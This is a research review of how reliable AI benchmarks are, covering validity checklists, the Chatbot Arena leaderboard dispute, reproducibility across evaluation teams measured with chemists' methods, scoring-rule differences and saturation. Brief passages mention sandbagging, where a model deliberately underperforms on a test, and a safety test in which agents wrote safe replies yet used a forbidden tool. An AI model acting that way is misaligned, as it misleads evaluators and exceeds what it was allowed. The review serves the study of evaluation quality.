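- Choose tasks that represent the whole phenomenon. Exams that ban calculators use convenient numbers, so they are a poor guide to how a model handles awkward ones.
- Explain the limitations of any reused material, and compare results on the old and new versions.
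- Prepare for contamination, which is the leak of test questions into training data, for example by keeping some questions secret.
- Report the uncertainty of scores and use statistics to compare models.
- Study the models' mistakes, to check that they come from a lack of the ability in question.
- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure.

The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and these include some that buyers and journalists follow closely.

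### Is practice improving?

Bean and colleagues chart how many papers discussed construct validity each year, but they don't say whether the share was rising. Their coded data is public, so other researchers could check, but a small change would be hard to detect. For example, with 200 benchmarks in each of two years, the share that used statistics would have to change by about seven percentage points to stand out from chance.

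Reviews can show a trend only if they use the same questions and the same kind of sample. In Reuel and colleagues' study, 10 of the 24 benchmarks (42%) reported repeated runs or uncertainty, compared with 16% in the later review. These figures don't show that reporting got worse, because the earlier study favoured well-known benchmarks and the later one took whatever the conferences had published.

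*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, cites one measure that is taken repeatedly. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40. The audit attributes this to AI systems becoming more complicated faster than reporting habits can adapt. Because the index grades companies, the fall does not show that benchmark papers have become worse.

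Criticism of benchmarks has grown. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, collected about 100 critical studies from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The studies came from fields as different as cybersecurity and ethnography, and the review sorted their complaints into nine groups. Some are technical, such as poor documentation, contamination and a failure to separate signal from noise. Others concern incentives, since companies gain from high scores whether or not the scores mean much. Newer worries include "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and "safetywashing", where apparent progress in safety is mostly progress in general ability.

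More criticism of benchmarks might mean that they are getting worse, that researchers are getting better at finding faults, or just that there are more benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues looked only for critical studies, starting from well-cited ones and following the citations, so their review is useful for learning what can go wrong but not for estimating how often it does. Some of the complaints date back to at least 2021, when, by their account, a survey found "surprisingly consistent critique" across many branches of machine learning, including errors in test sets and inadequate baselines.

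### Scores that nobody publishes

Reviewers of papers cannot see the results that companies leave out. Such omissions were the main issue in a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports. On the site's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

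*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million Chatbot Arena contests between 243 models. It found that some companies had tested many versions of a model in private and could then publish only the best version's score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even when the versions of the model are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models scoring in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

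How much a company could gain this way is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and report about 100 points for testing 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points for testing 20 in another. LMArena, which operates the site, estimates in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain is about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in.

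*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that defends the site, explains why the estimates are so far apart. The simulation drew each version's score from a bell curve, and the gain depends on the chosen width of that curve. The best of ten draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. The two scores for the identical models had margins of error of roughly 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if these are the usual 95% margins. Luck alone would then add about 16 points to the best of ten, so a gain of 100 points is possible only if voters really like some versions much more than others.

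LMArena sees nothing wrong with companies testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best one's score, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is right about luck, and that a 17-point difference between identical models is ordinary noise, though this also shows that a four-place lead on the leaderboard means little. But the programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply didn't address the point about unpublished scores. A company that tests 27 versions and keeps the one voters like best is selecting for what pleases voters on this site, and readers who see only one score can't tell how much selection went into it.

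Singh and colleagues tried to measure how far a model can improve on the Arena without improving elsewhere. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training data from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a judge model instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard results correlate very closely with the Arena's, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

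Some of the disagreement was only about definitions. LMArena accused Singh and colleagues of putting open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true figure was 40.9%. Their figure was 8.9%, and it covers only fully open-source models. They report another 29.7% for models whose developers release only the trained weights, for a total of 38.6%.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own site. LMArena said its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit on private versions and publication of every score, but LMArena's planned changes included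 neither.

### Rankings can survive when scores do not

In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt lists the criticisms of benchmarks: gaming, bias, overfitting and the exploitation of workers who label data. He then writes, "All of this is true." He still thinks that benchmarks drove much of the progress in machine learning, and that they could do so because rankings of models remain reliable even when the scores do not.

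His main evidence comes from ImageNet. By 2019 researchers had been tuning their models to the same test photographs for almost a decade, which statisticians warn against because a model can end up fitting the quirks of the test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, therefore built a new test of 10,000 photographs, copying the original procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same labelling instructions. Then they ran dozens of old and new models on it:

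| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model did much worse, but the order hardly changed. A simple formula predicts the new accuracy from the old:

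new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For ResNet-152 it predicts 66.7%, very close to the actual 67.0%.

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the new photographs being a little harder, after ruling out chance and overfitting to the old test. A test of 10,000 photographs has a margin of error of about one point, which is too small to explain the drop. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most tuning. They lost slightly less than the older ones, as the 1.11 in the formula implies. When the researchers used only the easiest pictures they had collected, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

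*ImageNot* (2024) introduced a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but is much messier and differs from it as much as possible in every other way. When the main models of the ImageNet era were trained from scratch on this dataset, they ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet, although their accuracy scores were different.

The defence has limits even for images. The ranking changed most at the top, where the first model fell to third and the fourth rose to first. Those two models had started only 0.4 points apart, so benchmarks separate good models from mediocre ones more reliably than they identify the best. A stable ranking is also of little help in deciding whether a model is good enough for a job or too dangerous to release, because those decisions depend on the absolute level of an ability, and the absolute scores did not replicate. A model that ranks first on two collections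 of photographs may still lack general visual understanding, which Raji and colleagues doubted anyone had tested.

### Why language models are harder to rank

Hardt doesn't think that the ImageNet experience carries over to language models, for three reasons.

First, ImageNet models all learned from the same training photographs, while language models learn from huge collections of text that outsiders cannot inspect. A worse model can score higher because its training text included far more material like the test. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), which criticizes the use of human tests, makes the same point. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. Outsiders may find this difficult when a company keeps its model closed.

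Language models also do many different things, so leaderboards combine many tasks into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election, where no method of combining votes is perfect. For example, a leaderboard might rank models by their average rank on three tasks. If model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models join, finishing behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth place on that task, its average rank becomes 2, and B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way, and that the problem grows as the tasks become more varied.

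His third reason is that models are becoming better than the people who grade them. Judge models can help, but they favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this with a sample of human grades. But when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

Differences between harnesses can also reverse a ranking. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes Hardt as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

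### What a checklist can miss

Reuel et al. and Bean et al. measured whether benchmark makers follow good practices, not whether their results are true. If the makers of CORE-Bench had run every model ten times and published margins of error, they would have met one of the most neglected criteria. But the scores would still have been wrong, with narrow margins of error, because the grading program would have rejected the same correct answers every time.

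Bean and colleagues checked GSM8K against their own recommendations and judged it generally valid, with a clear definition, original questions and repeated runs. But models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because GSM8K's questions had leaked into their training data.

A benchmark can also break a rule without much harm. Anyone could download the ImageNet test photographs and tune a model to them, but Recht and colleagues found that the models' rankings still held. So meeting more items on a checklist doesn't necessarily make a benchmark's results more trustworthy.

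The share of benchmarks that follow good practices can fall as well as rise, which is useful in an indicator of progress, and the review of 445 benchmarks provides a baseline. Its weakness is that benchmark makers control it. A paragraph about construct validity takes little effort to write, especially with a language model. If conferences began to require one, the share of benchmarks that include one could rise from 53.4% to nearly 100% without any change in the tests. The share that compared their results with more realistic settings, which was 5%, would be a better number to watch, because such a comparison takes much more work and can embarrass the benchmark's makers.

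Some newer audits look for errors in benchmark tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) notes that small mistakes in questions or answers can change scores enough to matter, which is why researchers have released corrected versions of benchmarks such as MMLU. Tests of AI agents are harder to check because a fault may appear only when the instructions, grading code and computer environment interact. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applied an automated check to 168 benchmarks. The check covered only tasks with verifiable answers, so tests that depend on subjective judgement, as many safety tests do, still need another method.

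Audits can go wrong too. One common kind of audit applies Regnault's test to a benchmark by changing details that should not matter. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audit of this kind, which covered two models and five safety benchmarks. They found that hidden software details could produce the audit's conclusions, and that none of its results was solid enough to count as confirmation under a six-point check. They present this as an illustration, and it is too small to show how often other audits fail.

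The most useful next step would be to test the checklists. Researchers could check whether benchmarks that score high on Reuel and colleagues' criteria rank models more consistently on new questions than benchmarks that score low, or better predict how the models perform at work. Akhtar and colleagues have done something similar for saturation, by comparing the design of 60 benchmarks with how soon each stopped separating the best models.

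## Whether different teams get the same result

A benchmark can meet every item on a checklist and still produce a score that no other team can reproduce. The direct way to check this is to have several teams measure the same model and compare their results. Analytical chemists have compared laboratories like this since at least the 1920s. AI evaluators started only recently, and in their few comparisons, the teams' results have differed widely.

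### How chemists measure agreement

Chemists test a method of analysis with a collaborative trial. An organiser sends every laboratory duplicate portions of the same materials, and the laboratories analyse them blind by a strictly defined method, as the Royal Society of Chemistry's *The amazing Horwitz function* (2004) explains. The usual statistics come from an international standard, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, which treats each result as a sum:

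result = m + B + e

Here m is the general mean, B is the laboratory's own bias, and e is random error. When a laboratory repeats its measurement, e changes and B stays the same. The duplicates therefore let the organiser separate two kinds of variation:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The repeatability standard deviation, s_r, is the typical spread of results when one laboratory repeats the same test. s_L is the spread of the laboratories' biases. The reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, combines the two and describes how much results from different laboratories tend to differ.

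In food-analysis trials from 1990 to 2000, the standard deviation of results across laboratories (s_R) was typically about twice the standard deviation within a laboratory (s_r), according to *The ‘Horwitz ratio’* (2015). At that ratio, the total variance is four times the within-laboratory variance. Three quarters of it therefore comes from differences between laboratories, which a laboratory can't detect by only repeating its own work.

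A proficiency test checks the laboratories instead of the method. Each laboratory analyses the same material in its own way and gets a score:

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / σ

The organiser chooses σ, the spread that counts as acceptable, and a z-score beyond 3 in either direction usually counts as a failure.

Many organisers take σ from the work of William Horwitz, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration. He compared the results of a great many trials and found that the spread between laboratories depended almost entirely on the concentration of the substance:

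σ_H = 0.02 × c^0.8495

The concentration c is the substance's share of the material's mass. For a pure substance, c is 1 and the expected spread is 2% of the value. Each hundredfold dilution doubles the relative spread, to 4% at a concentration of 1%, 8% at 0.01% and 16% at one part per million. The rule held for very different substances and techniques. Early results from one food-testing scheme gave a spread of about 5% at a concentration of 1%, slightly above the predicted 4%, because the laboratories had used different methods.

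Chemists use the curve to judge a new trial. They divide the observed s_R by σ_H, and *Horwitz ratio*, a definition from the international chemistry union IUPAC, gives the acceptable range as 0.5 to 2. A higher ratio suggests a poor method. LCGC Europe warns that a much lower one may mean the laboratories did not carry out the trial properly. Laboratories that compared notes, for example, would agree too closely.

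### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, government AI safety institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download this model, so all three could examine the same one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their results on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text:

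| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Highest minus lowest | 6.5 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| Standard deviation | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

On GSM8K, the three institutes' first results had a standard deviation about six times the stated errors. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples. The teams shared their code, read one another's logs, and found that the difference came from token limits and output parsing, which is how the harness extracts the final answer from the model's text. A model that can solve the problem gets no credit if the harness extracts the wrong part of the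 text or the token limit cuts the model off before it finishes.

After debugging, the standard deviation of the three laboratories' results was about 1.6 times the stated errors, which would be respectable in food analysis. But with only three results, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. The Royal Society of Chemistry calls even the usual 10 to 20 participants a small sample.

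The stated errors also make it too easy to conclude that the results agree. They match the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) for 1,319 questions, the size of GSM8K's test set, so they seem to measure how much a score would vary with the choice of questions. All three institutes used the same questions, so this variation affects them equally. The remaining gap of 1.6 points between the British and American results may therefore be real. Comparing the two runs question by question would be a way to check.

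The 6.5-point gap is the better indicator of how well evaluators agree, because the teams produced those results before they compared notes. Working together, they narrowed the gap to 1.6 points, but only because they had noticed that their results disagreed. If Singapore's faulty harness had happened to produce a score of 95, the teams would have had little reason to look for the fault.

The SQuAD results differed because the institutes chose different prompts on purpose, to see how much the prompt mattered. The American team spent extra time on detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering, while the other two gave it basic instructions. A reader who saw only the British score or only the American one could easily misunderstand what the model can do, so the institutes reported the range of scores across prompts.

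### The later joint exercises

The network's second exercise, in February 2025, tested two models in ten languages. This time the members agreed on prompts for the cybersecurity tests before they began, which saved time afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore ran the multilingual tests for everyone, and speakers of each language then checked the judge model's grades. The automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with the judge in several, especially Telugu and Farsi. Australia and Japan also reran the tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese on their own systems, though the network didn't report in its summary how far the results differed.

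A third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members tested two models in nine languages, on tasks that invited fraud or leaks of private information. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and then people graded the same records.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. These are poor results. The weaker of the two agents behaved safely in at most about 35% of tasks in any language, so a judge that failed all of that agent's attempts without reading them would have disagreed with people in at most about 35% of cases.

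The true disagreement may be larger, because the human graders could see the judges' verdicts and may have been influenced by them. Chemists analyse samples blind to avoid this problem. The rate is also based only on pass or fail, so a person and a judge who both marked an attempt as a fail, but for different reasons, count as agreeing.

AI judges that disagree on individual verdicts may still be useful for ranking models. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) had four models compare identical pairs of texts, and they agreed on only 66.2% of verdicts. But in *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the tested models almost exactly as human graders had, even though it graded answers to reworded questions. Errors on single answers can cancel out over a whole test if they don't favour particular models. A second judge, Qwen, broadly agreed with the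 human ranking but moved some models substantially, so evaluators have to check each judge.

### When one team repeats a test

Since s_R includes s_r, different teams' results can't be expected to agree more closely than one team's repeated runs. On some agent benchmarks, repeated runs don't agree very closely. LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks in which an agent must find and use the right software tools. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran it 23 times with the same model and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

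Chemists multiply s_r by 2.8 to get the repeatability limit, and the difference between two runs should fall within that limit 95% of the time. On LiveMCPBench the limit is 15 points, so if one model beats another by ten points and each has run once, the difference could easily be luck. An evaluator would need to run each model about 29 times to bring the standard deviation of its average score down to one point.

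The gap between the best and worst runs, 18.9 points here, tends to grow with the number of runs. With the same standard deviation, three runs would typically span about 9 points and 23 runs about 21. The standard deviation is therefore a better measure for comparing agreement from year to year.

Part of the variation comes from the agent, which takes a different path each time. The rest comes from the judge model, which writes new grading criteria for every task on every run and then applies them. Vaghasiya and colleagues couldn't tell how much each contributes because both changed on every run. To find out, someone would have to save one set of attempts and grade it repeatedly.

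Turning down a judge model's randomness may not make its verdicts repeatable. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a judge that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0, the setting supposed to make a model pick its most likely words. It also describes a benchmark for comparing two versions of a system, in which the measured difference changed by a median of 14.4 points between identical reruns, and once by 32.7. The benchmark's developers sensibly did not publish the figures from their first test runs, and they do not report an effect as an improvement if it is smaller than the spread between repeats.

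Repeated runs can also show which parts of a ranking are reliable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt, then redrew the sample of prompts thousands of times and ranked the models again on each draw. The data were enough to identify the worst model but not the best. The model in last place stayed there in 99% of draws, but the top two each kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four kept theirs in 27% to 48%.

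### The same outputs under different rules

Teams can also give identical outputs different scores, because their harnesses may use different scoring rules. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed and 20 end in software crashes. Its score is 40% if the harness counts the crashes as failures and 50% if it excludes them.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined how 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents handle failed, crashed or skipped attempts. None of them reports the number of such attempts next to the main score. The most common practice is to drop the failures without showing a count. Other repositories silently include them in the score, and some record them in a log that a reader of the score would not see.

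Masters and colleagues also found 37 cases in which two codebases would report different values for the same evidence. Some concern cost or running time, and others concern success. The success cases include the best-known disagreement between two harnesses, in which Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one and 48.8 with the other, mainly because they worded the prompts and extracted the answers differently.

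To see how much the rules alone can matter, Masters and colleagues took published outputs and scored them again:

| Benchmark | What changed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Scoring software | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | How the answer is extracted | 1.0 point |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Whether missing answers count as failures | Gap between two agents falls from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
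| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rule or judge model | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Checking the final database or the agent's steps | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | What counts as a pass | 20.9 points |

On MLE-Bench, agents passed 34.2% of contests when a pass meant beating the median human entry and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. This is the largest difference but the least worrying, because the two rules measure different things and a clear label would prevent confusion. The τ-bench result is more serious because changing the rule reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though both rules are supposed to show whether the agent did its job.

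The choice of rule made little difference for short answers but a large difference for most of the agent tasks, where there is more to decide about what counts. But Masters and colleagues could include only benchmarks with public outputs and at least two existing rules, so the table doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

### Identical samples are hard to guarantee

The ISO standard assumes that everyone measures exactly the same item. Every copy of an open model's weights is the same, but people can run them with different software. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of software affects the scores. The study ran three small models with five common programs and no random sampling. One program moved Llama's scores by 5.5 points on average, while none moved Gemma's by more than 1 point on average. With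 each program's default settings, which many people use, the choice of program could account for about 39% of the variation in scores.

Evaluators rarely record which service ran the model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered results for more than 22,000 models into one database and found that 98% of the entries lacked this information.

The models being tested can also become unavailable. Companies withdrew four of the eight models in Sarkar's study within ten weeks of his measurements, so nobody can repeat the study as he ran it. Evaluators can keep a model for later trials only if its developer lets people download it.

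### Remedies

Error bars are the easiest remedy, but they are still uncommon. Only 16% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. One team's error bar can cover chance variation in the questions and the model's answers, but not the team's own bias. A margin of 0.6 around Singapore's first GSM8K score would have been badly misleading. Other teams have to measure the same thing to estimate a team's bias.

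Shared harnesses directly reduce the differences between teams. Members of the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), have used Inspect, from the British institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore. The network's guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), recommends such harnesses, along with repeated trials, error estimates, full logs, and checks of judge models against human graders. It follows a December 2025 meeting at which members reached what CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, called a preliminary consensus.

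**Item-level data** are the model's answer and score on each question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* that benchmarks can't become scientific instruments without item-level data. They compare benchmarks to school examinations, where test makers study how people answered each question before they trust the total. They have also started a public collection of this data called OpenEval.

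Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, and compared the answers one by one with the official records. On one test, the rerun and the official record had no questions in common, because a software change had reordered the source data and the harness had picked different examples. On another, the official record for one model contained only empty answers, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real text. Comparing only average scores would have shown that the results differed, but not how the questions or answers differed.

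Published questions can leak into training data, so NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private. Teams could still publish a score for each question under a code number, which would be enough to find the questions where two runs' scores differ.

**Run records** preserve everything an agent did. Masters and colleagues propose a standard package, the rollout card, which contains the full record, the scoring rules and a list of what each score leaves out. Other researchers can then apply different scoring rules without running the agent again. They can also use the records to answer new questions. For example, Masters and colleagues examined 4,855 cases from a safety test's published records in which the agent's written reply was safe. In 1,002 of them, the agent had still used a forbidden tool.

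A company could still choose the most flattering rule, as Masters and colleagues acknowledge, but readers could at least see which rule it chose.

### Is the spread shrinking?

There is no evidence that different teams' results agree more than they used to. To show a trend, several teams would have to repeat the same comparison at intervals, and nobody has published such a series. The network came closest, since its second and third exercises both included a cybersecurity benchmark called Cybench. But the settings changed between the two, and only the British institute ran it in the second exercise. Dividing the work this way is efficient but produces fewer independent measurements of the same thing. Many results come from only one team, partly because a single programme produces so much of the quantitative data.

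The known gaps between teams' results are poor evidence of a trend. Two harnesses differed by 15 points on LLaMA 65B in 2023, three institutes by 6.5 points on GSM8K in 2024, and two harnesses by 36 points on CORE-Bench in 2025. These were different kinds of test, and the two harness gaps became well known because they were large.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open models. Only 8 included scores from rerunning the comparison models under one set-up, while 22 used at least some scores copied from other reports. Only 8 included any evaluation by a third party. Copying can also make it look as if two teams got the same result when only one of them measured it.

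Progress could be slow even with good records, as it has been in chemistry. Trials from the 1920s and the 1990s fall on the same Horwitz curve, although instruments improved enormously in between. Nobody has explained this, but the Royal Society of Chemistry has raised the possibility that laboratories stop improving a method once it seems good enough for its purpose. At very low concentrations, however, *Recent trends in inter-laboratory precision at ppb and sub-ppb concentrations* (Thompson, 2000) reports better agreement than the curve predicts. This may be a selection effect, because a method with the predicted spread would be nearly useless at those concentrations and chemists would have little reason to run a trial of it.

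AI evaluators would also need an equivalent of the Horwitz curve, because the raw spread can mislead in both directions. It shrinks as models approach a perfect score, because there is less room for results to differ. On a test of 1,319 questions, the sampling error alone falls from 1.4 points for a model that scores 50% to 0.3 points for one that scores 99%. The spread will probably grow as evaluators move from short questions to agents, even if they become more careful. A fairer indicator would divide the observed spread by the spread expected for that kind of test. In the GSM8K pilot, this ratio was about 6 before debugging and 1.6 after it.

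A proper trial would be simple. Each year, ten or more teams could test the same downloadable model on the same tasks, run each test at least twice, and submit their results before seeing anyone else's. The network has ten members, just enough for a trial of the size chemists use.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Different teams can agree on a score that is wrong. In one task in τ²-Bench, a newer version of τ-bench, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, so the agent correctly answered $708. The grading program marked this wrong because it checks for "1628", a total that includes reservations the customer had asked to cancel. Every team that runs this program will get the same wrong grade for the correct answer.

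Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts read the records of 496 tasks from four benchmarks to check for such errors. The official verdict was wrong in 92 cases (18.5%). Fixed grading programs were not reliably better than judge models. One such program had an error rate of 20%, although it would give the same record the same verdict every time.

A shared harness makes this problem harder to notice, because comparing scores won't reveal a fault that is in every team's environment. In the cybersecurity part of the network's third exercise, the British, Australian and European teams first matched their set-ups so that their results would be comparable. The agents ran into faults in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the scores may have been too low. People found the faults by reading the transcripts.

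NAAIMES also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a good way to catch a broken set-up, and it would probably have caught Singapore's. But it can also create artificial agreement if evaluators search harder for mistakes when their score differs from the published one than when it matches. Submitting results blind would help, because the organiser would see each team's score before the team adjusts it.

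Two harnesses written independently are less likely to share a fault than two copies of the same harness, as with Pouillet's three kinds of thermometer. Evaluators therefore need a shared harness to test whether teams can carry out the same procedure, and separate harnesses to test whether the result depends on that procedure.

Item-level data can point to some shared errors. If strong models fail a question that weak models pass, the official answer may be wrong, so Jiang and colleagues recommend looking for such questions. But someone still has to read what the model did. The experts in the 496-task audit needed 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task.

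## Whether tests keep telling models apart, and scores stay comparable over time

When all the leading models get the same score on a benchmark, the benchmark can't help anyone choose between them, even if different teams agree on that score. Evaluators then need a harder test and a way to compare its scores with the old ones. These needs conflict because new questions can separate the models again but may also change the scale, and then nobody can tell how much models have improved since last year.

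### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues propose an index that measures how far a benchmark has saturated, whether or not models have reached human level on it. The calculation needs only the number of questions, n, and the best and fifth-best scores on a leaderboard, s₁ and s₅, written as fractions:

1. Take the gap between the two scores: Δ = s₁ − s₅.
2. Shrink the number of questions to an "effective" number: n_eff = n^α, where α is between 0 and 1 and normally 0.5.
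3. Estimate the standard error of the gap: SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff).
4. Divide the gap by its standard error: R = Δ / SE.
5. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S reaches 0.7 and very high when it reaches 0.9.

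Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test of 1,000 questions. With α = 0.5, the 1,000 questions count as about 32. The standard error is then 7.2 points, R is 0.28 and S is 0.93, so the benchmark is very highly saturated. With α = 1, all 1,000 questions count. The standard error drops to 1.3 points, R rises to 1.56 and S falls to 0.09.

The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage has α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest would have standard errors so small that they would hardly ever count as saturated. A larger standard error is also reasonable because the usual formula leaves out errors from the harness, the prompt and the judge. But the adjustment grows with the number of questions, unlike those errors. Setting α to 0.5 multiplies the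 standard error by 3 on a test of 100 questions, by 6 on one of 1,000 and by 18 on one of 100,000.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much the choice matters. The order of the benchmarks, from most to least saturated, was similar with α = 0.5 and α = 1 (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five categories. They say that most of the others moved to a neighbouring category. Some of their own examples move much further when one applies the formula with α = 1:

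| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

So the index is fairly good for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but the number of benchmarks that count as saturated depends heavily on α.

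Neither value of α comes from measuring the error. One can check the index by applying it to five runs of a single model, which no test should be able to distinguish. On LiveMCPBench, the tool-use benchmark with 95 tasks, 23 runs of one model had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so the best of five such runs would typically beat the worst by 12 or 13 points. That gap gives S = 0.69 with α = 0.5, just short of high saturation. With α = 1, it gives S = 0.03, which would wrongly indicate that LiveMCPBench had separated the five runs very well.

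This happens because the standard error formula assumes the two models were picked in advance. The best and fifth-best models are the extremes of a group of five, so luck alone usually puts them further apart than two models chosen that way. A sounder index would replace α with a measurement. Evaluators could run one model five times and compare the gap between its highest and lowest scores with the gap between the best and fifth-best models.

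### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added widely cited benchmarks from research papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules and up-to-date leaderboards, and added some to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of the final 60 benchmarks.

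Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The difference is in the expected direction but not statistically significant. If each age group had about 20 benchmarks, chance alone would often produce a gap of 12 points.

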